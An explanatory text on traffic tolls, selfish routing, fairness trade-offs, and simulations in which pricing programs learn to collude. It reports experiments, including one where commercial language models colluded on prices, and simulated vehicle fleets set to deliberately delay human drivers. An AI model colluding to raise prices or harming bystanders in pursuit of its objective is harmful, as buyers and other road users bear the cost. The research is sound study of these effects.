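Suppose for now that all the drivers value time equally, so that a toll can be expressed in minutes. Only the difference between the two roads affects a driver's choice, so the authority can leave B free and charge 6.7 minutes' worth on A, the difference between the marginal costs of 14.3 and 7.6. The travel time and toll on A then total 12.1 + 6.7 = 18.8 minutes, the same as on B, and 597 drivers choose A, which makes the system optimum an equilibrium.

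Before any revenue is returned, every driver is worse off than without the toll. Each trip costs 18.8 minutes' worth of time and money, up from 16.4. The authority has collected 597 tolls, worth about 4,000 minutes. If it shares this equally among all 1,000 drivers, each gets back 4.0 minutes' worth, and the net cost falls to 14.8, which is 1.6 less than without the toll. The total saving is therefore 1,600 minutes' worth, so a private operator that kept the full 4,000 would leave the drivers 2,400 worse off. The toll and the traffic are the same in both cases, so whether drivers gain or lose depends only on the refund rule.

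Some tolls may avoid this problem. The Cato Institute's *Can Tolling Help Everyone?* argues that a carefully designed toll on some of a highway's lanes can make everyone better off even before anybody spends the revenue.

The result is less simple when drivers value time differently. Suppose that 597 of them value a minute at 40 cents and the other 403, who are poorer, value it at 10 cents. A $1 toll on A is enough to make the poorer drivers take B, where they lose 24 cents each, while the richer drivers stay on A. The richer drivers each save time worth $1.71, so they gain about 71 cents after paying the toll. Refunding 60 cents to every driver leaves the poorer drivers 36 cents better off and the richer ones $1.30 better off.

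Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, study how to avoid such effects. They cite an earlier theorem that any road toll increases wealth inequality among people travelling between the same two places. They prove that a suitable combination of tolls and refunds can lower the total cost of travel and leave every group of users better off, without increasing inequality. The refunds depend on people's group, not their route, since a refund paid only to drivers on A would cancel the toll. But to set the refunds, the authority must know each group's income, destination and value of time, so Jalota and colleagues describe their results as theoretical limits.

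Real refunds are cruder. *Using the Revenues from Congestion Pricing*, a 1992 case study of Southern California, calculated that time savings, a travel allowance and tax cuts would together compensate most commuters. Sallee and Tarduno (2023), in *Congestion Pricing Can Be Equitable*, estimate from an experiment in Seattle that about half of the revenue must be returned to households in equal payments to keep road pricing from being regressive. Even a scheme that favours poorer households on average will leave many of them worse off.

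### Taking turns

The drivers can also share the gain without money. Suppose they form five groups of 200 and take turns, with three groups on A and two on B each day. With 600 drivers on A, the trip takes 12.2 minutes on A and about 18.8 on B. Over five days, everyone has three short trips and two long ones, averaging 14.8 minutes, the same as with the toll and refund. Nobody has to know what anyone's time is worth.

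A rota isn't an equilibrium on any single day, because a driver whose turn it is to take B could save more than six minutes by taking A. It therefore needs enforcement, or a common operator that routes all the cars. A toll leaves each driver free to choose, and a developer can build it into the reward of a vehicle that learns its own routes.

### What selfish routing costs

Total travel time at the user equilibrium is about 11% higher than at the optimum. The ratio of the two totals, here about 1.11, is called the price of anarchy. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road is a constant plus an amount proportional to the road's traffic.

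A network with only two roads can reach the bound. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. At the user equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road because it is never slower than the fixed one, and the trip takes an hour. At the optimum, half of the drivers take the fixed road for 1 hour and half take the variable road for 0.5 hours, so the average trip takes 0.75 hours.

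The worst case gets worse when delays rise more steeply with traffic, but not when the road network is more complicated, as Roughgarden (2002) showed in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*. If the variable road in the same example takes x² hours, the ratio rises to about 1.63, and it grows without limit as the power of x increases.

Braess's paradox, a second classic result about selfish routing, is that a new road can make everybody's trip longer. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city from west to east. The northern route starts with a narrow street that takes q/50 minutes when q drivers use it, followed by a wide road that always takes 20 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 10 + 20 = 30 minutes.

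Now the city builds a very fast link from the end of the northern narrow street to the start of the southern one. The first driver to use it needs only about 20 minutes, because she avoids both wide roads. Others follow until all 1,000 use both narrow streets, which then take 20 minutes each, so everyone needs 40 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would still need 40, with 20 on a crowded narrow street and 20 on a wide road.

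The link has made every trip a third longer, the largest increase the 4/3 bound allows. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) surveys similar limits on the paradox for other kinds of delay. The drivers have the same objective and the same opportunities throughout, so only the design of the network can explain the change. No driver has exploited another, however, because they all lose equally.

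### How unfair the best routing can be

*How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* (Roughgarden, 2002) measures how unequal efficient routing can be by dividing the longest trip time at the system optimum by the trip time at the user equilibrium. In the two-road example, the ratio is 18.8/16.4, or about 1.15. Roughgarden proves that the ratio can't exceed p + 1 if delays grow with at most the p-th power of traffic, so the limit is 2 for linear delays and 3 for the quadratic delays in the example. If delays can be arbitrarily steep, there is no limit.

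With quadratic delays, no trip at the optimum takes more than three times the equilibrium time. At the optimum, a driver's own time plus the delay she adds for others is the same on every route in use, and this sum is at most three times her own time. If one trip took more than three times the equilibrium time, the sum would also exceed three times the equilibrium time on every route in use, so every driver's own time would be longer than at equilibrium. Total travel time would then be higher than at equilibrium, which is impossible because the optimum minimizes it.

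Roughgarden's example shows that nearly doubling some drivers' travel time may save the others very little. In a numerical version, 1,000 drivers choose between a road that always takes 1.98 hours and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. At the user equilibrium, all of them take the variable road, and the trip takes an hour. At the optimum, ten drivers take the slow road. Each of them loses about 59 minutes, and the other 990 save 36 seconds each. The net saving is only six minutes across all drivers, but a planner who minimizes total travel time would still send the ten drivers, whom Roughgarden calls "martyrs", down the slow road.

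A worst-case measure would give the same score if there were 500 of those drivers instead of ten. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) therefore proposes measuring users' average envy, and proves a tight bound on it at the optimum for one class of delays. However, an average can hide a serious loss to a small group.

Planners can also restrict the optimum directly. Roughgarden notes that Jahn, Möhring and Schulz had already developed a method that minimizes total travel time while limiting the length of routes, so that nobody's trip is much longer than at the user equilibrium. If no trip in the two-road example may take more than 10% longer than the equilibrium time of 16.4 minutes, about 640 drivers take A at 13.2 minutes and 360 take B at 18.0. Compared with the unrestricted optimum, the difference between the roads falls from 6.7 minutes to 4.8, while the mean rises by about 0.1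 minutes, to 14.9. With a 5% limit, the mean is 15.4. In *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues study when almost fair and near-optimal routings exist in networks that offer several alternatives for each trip.

### What no trading rule can guarantee

Charging agents for the costs they impose works on roads partly because the authority collects money that it can return. Using the same method for a trade between one buyer and one seller creates a deficit. Suppose again that the buyer values the item at $60 and the seller values it at $40. Following the logic of the second-price auction, the buyer should pay $40, the value the seller gives up, and the seller should receive $60, the value she creates for the buyer. Both would then have a reason to report their values honestly, but somebody else would have to supply the $20 difference.

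Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule fully solves the problem. They assume that each side knows only its own value, that the two values are independent, and that each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. No rules can then meet all of these conditions at once:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
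- Each side, knowing its own value, can expect to do at least as well as by staying away.
- Nobody outside the trade contributes money.

The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure. Given any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their values and then carry out the strategies they would have used. Since those strategies were already best replies, neither side could gain by lying to the mediator. This argument, known as the revelation principle, means that a proof only has to check rules under which both sides report honestly.

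Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. The buyer can pretend to value the item less than she does, and the seller can pretend to value it more, so the rules have to leave each of them enough profit to make honesty worthwhile. For fully efficient trade, these profits average $16.67 per side, or $33.33 in total. But the trades create an average surplus of only $16.67, so an outsider would have to supply the other $16.67.

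Without a subsidy, no rules can do better in this case than to produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Having both sides write down a price and trade at the midpoint achieves this. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of his plus $8.33. With values of $40 and $60, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade and lose a combined gain of $20. Over all possible pairs of values, this procedure still captures about 84% of the available gains, because the trades that fail are the less valuable ones.

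The theorem concerns lost trades and doesn't determine who should get the surplus. But it limits what a designer can do about unequal information. An agent with private knowledge must get something for revealing it, so rules that try to remove its whole advantage will also prevent some worthwhile trades.

The assumptions matter as well. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's can only be $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that full efficiency is sometimes possible if the value people place on money can vary with their wealth.

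Even under the original assumptions, the loss may be tolerable. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that traders lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results showing that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. One way to reduce the loss is therefore to pool many traders, for instance in a batch auction that collects orders and clears them together.

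The designer of the rules may not want to maximize the traders' gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite also work out the rules that a broker would choose to maximize its own profit. With values between $0 and $100, their method implies that the broker would allow a trade only when the values differ by at least $50. The two traders' combined gains would fall from an average of $14.06 under the rules that are best for them to $4.17, and the broker would make another $4.17. This supports the view that rules decide who gains, but it also shows that the power to write the rules is itself an advantage over the traders.

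### The price of fairness

A designer who wants a fair allocation may have to accept a lower total payoff. The price of fairness is the proportion of the highest possible total payoff lost by choosing the fair allocation. When agents A, B and C shared 12 hours of computing time, an hour was worth 2 points to A or B and 1 point to C. Giving all the hours to A and B would produce 24 points, while giving each agent an equal payoff of 6 points would produce 18, so the price of fairness is 25%. If fairness means equal hours instead, the total is 20 points and the price of fairness is about 17%.

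Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) derived general limits on the share of the maximum total payoff that is lost under a fairness rule. One limit applies to the rule of making the worst-off agent's payoff as high as possible. If n agents would each get the same payoff when the designer favoured them alone, and the designer can mix allocations freely, the loss is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². That is 11% for two agents but 96% for 100. The result rules out a general guarantee that the loss is small in large groups, although it may be far below the limit in a particular case. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) addresses how a designer should choose an objective when both efficiency and fairness matter.

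The efficiency lost to fairness also depends on the period over which the designer compares the agents. On the two roads, the best way to give everyone the same travel time every day is the user equilibrium, which adds 11% to total travel time. If travel times only need to be equal over a five-day rota, fairness adds almost nothing.

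## The view that simulations show only what is possible

Much of the argument so far rests on models, such as Cogliano and colleagues' simulated economy and the city with two roads. A sceptic can accept all of these models' results and still deny that they settle whether exploitation is inherent in systems of interacting agents, or whether designers can prevent it. Each result follows from one set of assumptions, and another modeller could start from different, equally reasonable ones.

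### Sufficient but not necessary

Marks (2012), in *Analysis and synthesis*, puts the objection in logical terms. A simulation combines many assumptions, such as equations, parameter values and starting conditions. If a run produces exploitation, those assumptions together are sufficient for it, but the run doesn't show that they are necessary, because another combination might also produce it. If a run doesn't produce exploitation, it shows only that this exact combination is not sufficient, and a single assumption may be responsible for the absence.

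To show that an assumption is necessary, a researcher would have to check that no model without it gives the same outcome, which is practical only when there are few alternatives. Twenty assumptions with two versions each make more than a million models, which would take about two years to run at a minute each. Marks cites Watson and Crick's model of DNA, built from metal rods and brass, as a simulation that did find the answer. Other scientists' experiments had ruled out so many structures that the two knew when they had the right one, although the title of their 1953 paper referred only to "a structure".

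Studies of interacting agents rarely start with such tight constraints. Marks describes simulated managers who set the prices of coffee brands in a supermarket. If they maximize profit and their weekly prices resemble the real ones, profit-seeking could explain the real prices, but other explanations may fit equally well.

Modellers can also adjust a model after seeing what it produces. Calibration is an accepted way to do this, in which they change the parameters until the output matches historical data. The match is weak evidence for the model because the modeller arranged it. Marks calls a model complete but inaccurate if it reproduces everything that happened but also produces things that never happened. A pricing model that gives competitive prices under some settings and monopoly prices under others could fit almost any market if the modeller picks the settings after seeing the data.

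### Two sellers that learn to charge more

Economists have argued for years about simulations in which pricing programs seem to learn to collude, which makes them a good test of the sceptic's case. The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers repeatedly set prices at the same moment for similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers buy one of the products or neither, and the share who buy from seller 1 is

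q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A seller that undercuts the other gains customers, but some stay with the dearer product because they prefer it.

If each seller maximizes its profit for the current round, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round and the competitive baseline. The sellers' combined profit is highest if both charge about 1.92, as a monopolist would.

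| | Price | Customers who buy | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 94% | 0.223 |
| A common result in the simulation | 1.78 | 83% | 0.322 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 73% | 0.337 |

At a price of 1.78, buyers pay 21% more than the competitive price of 1.47, and about 12% of those who would have bought at 1.47 don't buy. If this is exploitation, it is because buyers are worse off than they would be at the competitive price.

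Each seller uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and action. Each number estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that situation, with later profit counting for less. After each round, the program moves the number for the action it took part of the way towards the profit it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest number but sometimes picks one at random, and in this experiment it picked at random less often over time.

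A situation here is the pair of prices from the previous round. The sellers can choose from 15 prices, so there are 225 situations and each program has 3,375 numbers to learn. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. For every combination, the average profit was between 70% and 90% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit. With the settings they examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

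### Why neither seller undercuts the other

Economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes it worthwhile for each firm to keep its price up. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round.

Suppose both programs are charging 1.78. If one cuts its price to 1.62, its profit rises by about 10% in that round. In the next round, the other program lowers its price to about 1.54, and the first program charges only slightly more than that. Both then return to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. On average, the price war leaves the first program's discounted profit 3–4% lower than if it had never cut its price. The punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions.

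The behaviour was emergent, because nobody had instructed the programs to collude or punish, and they could communicate only through their prices. It depended on the programs' memory and on the weight they gave to future profits. Programs that had no record of the last round's prices made only modest extra profits. When the next round's profit was weighted at 35% of current profit instead of 95%, the gain fell to 16%, and the spacing of the permitted prices alone could produce a gain of about 12%.

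The view that unequal positions produce exploitation only partly fits this case, because the sellers were identical. When Calvano and colleagues gave one seller lower costs, the seller with higher costs gained disproportionately from collusion.

### Learning time and synchronized rivals

The programs learn very slowly. At the midpoint of the settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about 19 months if sellers change prices every minute and more than 2,300 years if they change them daily. Calvano and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and note that prices start to rise long before the programs settle.

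Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) consider this a serious weakness. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's goals. They also object that the simulated rivals are committed to the same algorithm, parameters and permitted prices, and start at the same moment. A real firm would have little reason to stick to this arrangement, because the first alternative pricing rule outperforms Q-learning. They think firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronize this closely, in which case the high prices would be agreed rather than emergent. They conclude that competition authorities don't yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing programs, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or code them with collusive intent.

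Similar conditions appear in simulated financial markets. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) describes simulations by Cartea and colleagues (2022) in which traders learned without observing their competitors' actions. Prices sometimes moved away from the competitive level, but apparently only if the traders used the same learning algorithm and started learning at the same time. The effect disappeared with five or more competitors.

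Pastushkov's own simulation gives the opposite result for large groups. In it, 100 traders learn how much of their wealth to bid for a fixed number of shares. An example with two traders shows why bidding less can be profitable. Suppose there are 100 shares, each of which will pay out $30, and the share price is the total amount bid divided by 100. If each trader bids $750, the price is $15, each gets 50 shares and gains $750, and neither can do better by changing only its own bid. If each bids $500 instead, they get the same shares for $10 and gain $1,000 each. The traders' combined extra gain of $500 comes from the seller, who is outside their group.

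Pastushkov finds that traders often learn this kind of restraint even in a market of 100. He calls it pseudo-collusion because there is no punishment for bidding more. He also cites Winston Dou of the Wharton School and colleagues (2024), who found pseudo-collusive behaviour among learning traders with unequal information when the market makers, who set prices, followed a fixed rule.

The studies that Pastushkov surveys disagree about other conditions too. Rocher and colleagues (2023) found that sellers with different algorithms can still reach high prices if one of them takes account of how the others learn and manipulates them. Hettich (2021) found that neural networks speed up the learning, but that collusion disappears in markets with up to ten firms. Identical algorithms that start together may therefore be necessary in Cartea and colleagues' model but not in others, which is Marks's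 point.

### Collusion or failure to learn

A program may also charge too much because it has learned badly. For example, it might try a low price only while its rival is still setting prices at random, then stop experimenting before it can discover that the low price would now be profitable.

Calvano and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which programs acting as sellers chose how much to produce. The programs produced less than they would have in the competitive equilibrium, which kept prices high. But they produced even less when they had no memory and no foresight. A seller without memory can't punish a rival, so its low output can't be collusion in the economists' sense. Some economists call this "collusion by mistake", a phrase Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) used in the title of a paper that asks whether algorithmic sophistication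 drives high profits.

If a firm's software overcharges by mistake, the high prices may not last, because the firm can earn more by replacing the software. The firm has no such reason to replace software that is already close to the best reply to its rival, so buyers may overpay for longer.

To test for mistakes, Calvano and colleagues calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions both programs were playing a best reply, and programs lost an average of only 0.2% of their profit by not playing one. Together with the punishments, this is good evidence that the programs in this market had learned to collude.

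Small changes in the learning method can still alter the result. According to Pastushkov, Asker and colleagues found no collusion when the programs also learned from prices they could have charged but didn't. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, reaffirms that programs which learn only from the action they took learn genuine collusion if they explore at random. It attributes the disagreement to the use of programs that explored mechanically in the work it replies to. The number of permitted prices can matter too. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, sellers who take turns changing their prices can learn a collusive equilibrium when they have few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly end up in cycles, though still above the competitive level.

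### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, replace some of this trial and error with a proof about domination-avoiding learners. An action is δ-dominated if a single other action would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. In the long run, a domination-avoiding learner almost never plays δ-dominated actions, provided that δ is small enough.

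The market in Calvano and colleagues' experiment shows why this rules out collusion. The highest permitted price is 1.97. If its rival charges that much, a seller earns the most in the current round by charging about 1.68, and its best price is lower if the rival charges less. A price of 1.68 therefore always earns more in the current round than any higher price, so both learners give up everything above it. Once neither charges more than 1.68, they give up prices above 1.56 for the same reason, then those above 1.51 and 1.49, and so on towards 1.47.

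Nisan and Zerah prove that two domination-avoiding sellers in a symmetric market of this type will, in the long run, almost always charge within two price steps of the competitive price. This holds for any finite list of prices that spans the competitive one. Domination-avoiding learners include all mean-based learners, which choose whatever has done best so far, and all learners with no swap regret. Ordinary no-regret learning doesn't guarantee near-competitive prices. They construct no-regret sellers that reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers have to buy from one of the two.

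A buyer that uses mean-based learning can therefore lose nearly all its gains to a seller that plans ahead, but two sellers that both use it can't keep prices high at buyers' expense.

Q-learning is not domination-avoiding because it takes future profit into account. When a Q-learning program and its rival both charge 1.78, the program would have earned more in every such round by charging 1.68, but its table also reflects the price war that follows a cut. Memory alone would not take a learner out of the class, since Nisan and Zerah show that a domination-avoiding learner remains one if it runs a separate copy of itself for each of a finite number of remembered situations. They expect that sufficiently clever agents will not be domination-avoiding and will be able to collude.

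The proof is stronger evidence than a set of simulation runs because it covers every learner in the class. It supports the view that designers can prevent exploitation, at least in a symmetric market with two sellers and this kind of demand. But sellers choose their own pricing software, and a seller that could earn more with a forward-looking program has no reason to choose a domination-avoiding one unless someone requires it.

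### Similar prices from different causes

Prices can also be high because customers have no other supplier. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four power generators that learn to bid in a small network. They created 18 markets by combining three levels of demand, three levels of cost difference between the generators, and a network with or without limits on its transmission lines. Without the limits, prices were usually only modestly above what they would have been if every generator had bid its true cost. The markups were much larger when the lines had limits.

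Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of the markets with line limits for closer study and applied three tests of collusion:

- **Punishment:** They made one generator maximize its immediate profit and checked whether the others responded by lowering their bids for a while.
- **Short sight:** They trained the programs again with very little memory or foresight, to find out whether the high bids needed either.
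- **Best replies:** They let the generators take turns switching to their most profitable immediate bid. In a collusive market, profits should rise at first and then fall below their earlier level as the others respond.

In the two markets with low demand, the other generators punished the deviation, and best replies led to lower profits. In the market with medium demand, the other generators did not clearly punish the deviation, and the deviating generator kept its gain. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices there to structural market power, which a generator has when line limits prevent cheaper power from reaching its customers.

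Training the programs with little memory or foresight removed the punishments in the low-demand markets but didn't consistently lower the bids. Part of the markup there probably also came from the network. A regulator might therefore barely change prices by stopping the programs from punishing one another, and could have more effect by adding transmission capacity.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in all 18 markets, then chose the three that looked most suspicious and suitable for testing. One requirement was that a generator could gain by deviating, which is also part of what the best-reply test looks for. This is a sensible way to find out whether collusion can happen, and they report the selection openly, but two cases out of three do not show how common it is. The training method also allowed the part of each program that evaluates its bids to use joint market information,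 which competing firms might not share. They describe the results as an alarm bell and not as conclusive.

### Retraining one agent at a time

Before asking whether a simulated market resembles a real one, a researcher can check whether its agents have finished learning. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, do this for a simulated electricity market with ten generators. Their test has four steps:

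1. Train all ten programs together until prices and profits settle.
2. Freeze nine of them, so that they keep their strategies and stop experimenting.
3. Retrain the remaining program to earn as much as it can against the frozen nine.
4. Compare its profit before and after on the same sample of demand, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the others.

If no program gains much, the market is close to a Nash equilibrium. The average gain was about 0.2%. The largest was about 1.3%, for a generator whose daily profit rose from $201,244 to $203,792.

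These figures may be too low. Six of the ten programs earned less after retraining, and Xu and colleagues recorded their gains as zero. Profit for one of the six fell from $143,990 to $140,142, although the program could have kept its old profit by keeping its old strategy. The retraining had evidently failed to find the best strategy in those cases, so it might have missed larger gains elsewhere. In a simpler market where Xu and colleagues could calculate the best possible profit, the same learning method fell about 3.3% short of it, which is more than any gain in the main test.

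The simpler market also shows why the test is useful. Programs that used any of three common methods for turning their output into valid bids settled at profits 31–33% below the best possible level. Their training curves had levelled off, so a researcher looking only at these could have mistaken the result for an equilibrium. A better method removed nearly all the shortfall in the same market with the same learning algorithm.

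Passing the test makes it less likely that a pattern is an accident of unfinished learning, but it doesn't show that the market is competitive or fair. Calvano and colleagues also used an exact calculation and found an average loss of 0.2% from imperfect replies, in a market where buyers were paying close to the monopoly price. When a rival punishes price cuts, keeping the price high is the best reply. The test also can't rule out that two programs could gain by changing together. It doesn't check whether any assumptions are realistic, including those about generators' costs or, in the traffic studies, how drivers choose their routes.

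### Language models as simulated people

Some simulations replace simple learning rules with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it. Nisan and Zerah cite experiments by Fish and colleagues in which commercial language models also learned to collude on prices. If a firm could use the same model to set its prices, such an experiment tests the actual product, though in an artificial market.

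Researchers who use a language model in place of a human shopper or driver must also assume that the model behaves as people do in the same situation. An answer that sounds human is weak evidence for this, because training rewards the model for sounding human. The model's training data may also include famous bargaining experiments. If a simulated buyer rejects an unfair offer, it could be repeating a published result, in which case the rejection is not new evidence about buyers.

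The wording of the instructions adds more parameters. Telling a model that it is "a careful shopper" or "a busy parent" may change what it pays, and so may a rephrasing that a person would ignore. A researcher who tries ten versions and reports the one with the most realistic prices has calibrated the model, perhaps without noticing. Reporting all ten would show how much the result depends on the wording, but even a result that holds under every wording needs a comparison with real people. Retraining one agent at a time wouldn't replace that comparison, since real shoppers may not play a best reply.

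It is also harder to find out why a language model acted as it did. Calvano and colleagues could remove a seller's memory by changing one setting, and could see what the seller would do in all 225 situations. A language model has no single setting for greed or foresight, and telling it to be less greedy may change other behaviour too.

### What a controlled simulation can still establish

Simulations can be informative even if they show only what is possible. Marks notes that they can disprove a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, two sellers' pricing programs learned to collude without communicating, which disproves the claim that such programs can't, regardless of what real firms do.

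Researchers can also use a simulation to identify causes within its model, because they can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Nobody can erase the memory of every generator in a real power market to see what happens to prices. Outsiders often can't find out which software a firm uses, so economists must infer the software's effects from prices, as they have tried to do with petrol stations.

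The limits on what a simulation can prove often matter less to designers. Marks observes that engineers are usually content with a solution that works and don't need to know whether it is the only one. Designers can also use simulations to reject bad designs early. If two simple Q-learning programs can keep prices high under a proposed auction rule, the designer has good reason to revise it before any customer pays those prices. A good result in simulation is weaker evidence, because a rule that keeps prices down when the sellers use Q-learning may fail when they plan further ahead.

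## Do self-interested vehicle fleets make other drivers worse off?

A fleet that finds quicker routes for its own cars may slow the drivers around it. Researchers can measure that delay in simulated traffic. They can also vary the fleet's size, its objective and the surrounding drivers, which helps separate the effects of unequal positions from those of the designer's choices.

### One fleet with five objectives

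The simulated city with a short road, A, and a longer one, B, comes from *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, a 2025 study by Jamróz, Akman and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. CAVs are connected and autonomous vehicles. Each of the 1,000 drivers learns only from her own trips. After each trip, she updates her estimate of that road's travel time, giving the latest trip a weight of 20%. She also has a fixed preference for one of the roads, and about one day in ten she picks a road at random.

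On day 200, when traffic has settled, an operator takes over some of the cars and decides how many of them use each road. The fleet's cars drive exactly as the human drivers do, so any advantage must come from their routes. The operator minimizes a weighted sum of travel times, for which Jamróz and colleagues tried five pairs of weights.

| Strategy | Weight on fleet's time | Weight on humans' time | Small fleet | Large fleet |
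|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet gains, humans lose | Both gain, humans gain more |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Fleet loses, humans gain | Total travel time reaches its minimum |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Fleet loses, humans gain | Humans gain at a very high cost to the fleet |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Fleet gains, humans lose | Traffic swings between the roads and all trips get longer |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Fleet gains, humans lose | Much the same as malicious |

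A negative weight means that the operator tries to lengthen human trips. A disruptive operator will add up to nine minutes to its own cars' travel time to delay human drivers by one minute. A fleet can change roads overnight, while human drivers need many days to notice that conditions have changed, and both hostile strategies exploit this difference. The operator can keep crowding the road that most human drivers are using, so traffic never settles. If the fleet is large, its own cars get stuck too.

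The selfish strategy is the most worrying of the five because a company could adopt it without wanting to harm anyone. Jamróz and colleagues reran the main experiment ten times for selected fleet sizes and found that the changes in travel time were statistically significant.

### Why size changes the result

If 670 of the 1,000 drivers take A, the travel-time formulas give about 14.0 minutes on A and 17.6 on B. The difference persists because some drivers like B enough to accept a longer trip. An operator that moves one of its cars from B to A saves about 3.6 minutes. The extra car adds less than two seconds to each trip on A, or about 18 minutes over 670 trips. Drivers on B save about five minutes in total because their road is slightly emptier. The move therefore adds about 13 minutes to everyone else's combined travel time.

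A selfish operator counts only the part of this delay that falls on its own cars. With 50 cars, all on A, the fleet bears about 1.3 of the 18 minutes, so the move is worthwhile. With 200 cars on A, it would bear about 5.4 minutes, more than the 3.6 it gains. The operator then does better by sending some of its cars along B, which makes A quicker for everybody.

In the simulations, a small selfish fleet sends all its cars along A, but as the fleet grows towards the whole city, the proportion it sends there falls to about 60%, the system optimum. Human drivers start to gain when the fleet's share of traffic reaches roughly 25%. Beyond that point they gain more than the fleet does, because most of the cars that leave A belong to the fleet.

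The improvement comes with greater inequality. Jamróz and colleagues measure inequality by the standard deviation of all travel times, which rises as traffic approaches the optimum, where travel times on the two roads differ by 6.7 minutes. A large selfish fleet therefore makes travel times across the city less equal, but leaves human drivers better off than before it arrived.

### What there is to exploit

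A small fleet gains only because A is quicker than B. If human drivers cared only about time, both roads would take 16.4 minutes, and a small fleet could not find a better route. Jamróz and colleagues tested this by varying how much drivers' tastes differed. A selfish fleet had its largest advantage when it was small and tastes varied widely. When drivers chose almost entirely by travel time, the selfish fleet shortened trips for both groups, especially when the fleet's share was larger.

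Light traffic also helps the fleet. With 250 drivers in the city, A takes 6.25 minutes even if everyone uses it, while B always takes at least 15. The operator can send every car along A with little risk of delaying its own fleet, and it saves nearly nine minutes on each trip that a human would have made along B. Human drivers lose a little time because A gets busier, and more as the fleet grows. In very heavy traffic, both roads are slow and each extra car causes long delays, so the fleet has little to gain from choosing routes differently.

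The loss in light traffic is a weak basis for calling the fleet exploitative. By the same formulas, moving a car from B to A shortens its trip by at least 8.75 minutes and delays all the other drivers by no more than 2.5 minutes combined. The human drivers on A are worse off than before only because they had been benefiting from other people's preference for a slower road, and it is hard to argue that they were entitled to that benefit.

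The simulated operator also has information that no real company could match, with perfect predictions of how many human drivers will use each road that day and an exact model of how traffic affects travel times. Jamróz and colleagues expect fleets to find more opportunities in real cities, where there are more routes and people choose less consistently. But they acknowledge that real fleets will have less precise information and that human drivers may have more. A navigation app that directs people to the quicker road would remove much of the difference in travel times that a small fleet relies on.

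### Fleets that also help other drivers

An earlier paper, *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Houshmand, Wollenstein-Betech and Cassandras, 2019), reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that a fleet that minimizes only its own total travel time can also shorten other drivers' trips. One of its test cases was a network of the kind that produces Braess's paradox.

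The city with the very fast link shows how this can happen. All 1,000 drivers there used both narrow streets and needed 40 minutes. If an operator controls 200 of the cars and sends 100 along each of the two old routes, each narrow street carries 900 cars and takes 18 minutes. The fleet's cars then need 18 + 20 = 38 minutes, two fewer than before. The human drivers, who still use both narrow streets, need 36 minutes, which saves them four.

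Houshmand and colleagues found that a small fleet made no difference to anyone in their version of this network. Changing the travel time on the example's wide roads from 20 minutes to 21 shows why. A car that switches to an old route then loses a minute and saves each of the fleet's other cars only a fiftieth of a minute, so an operator with fewer than about 50 cars has no reason to divert any of them.

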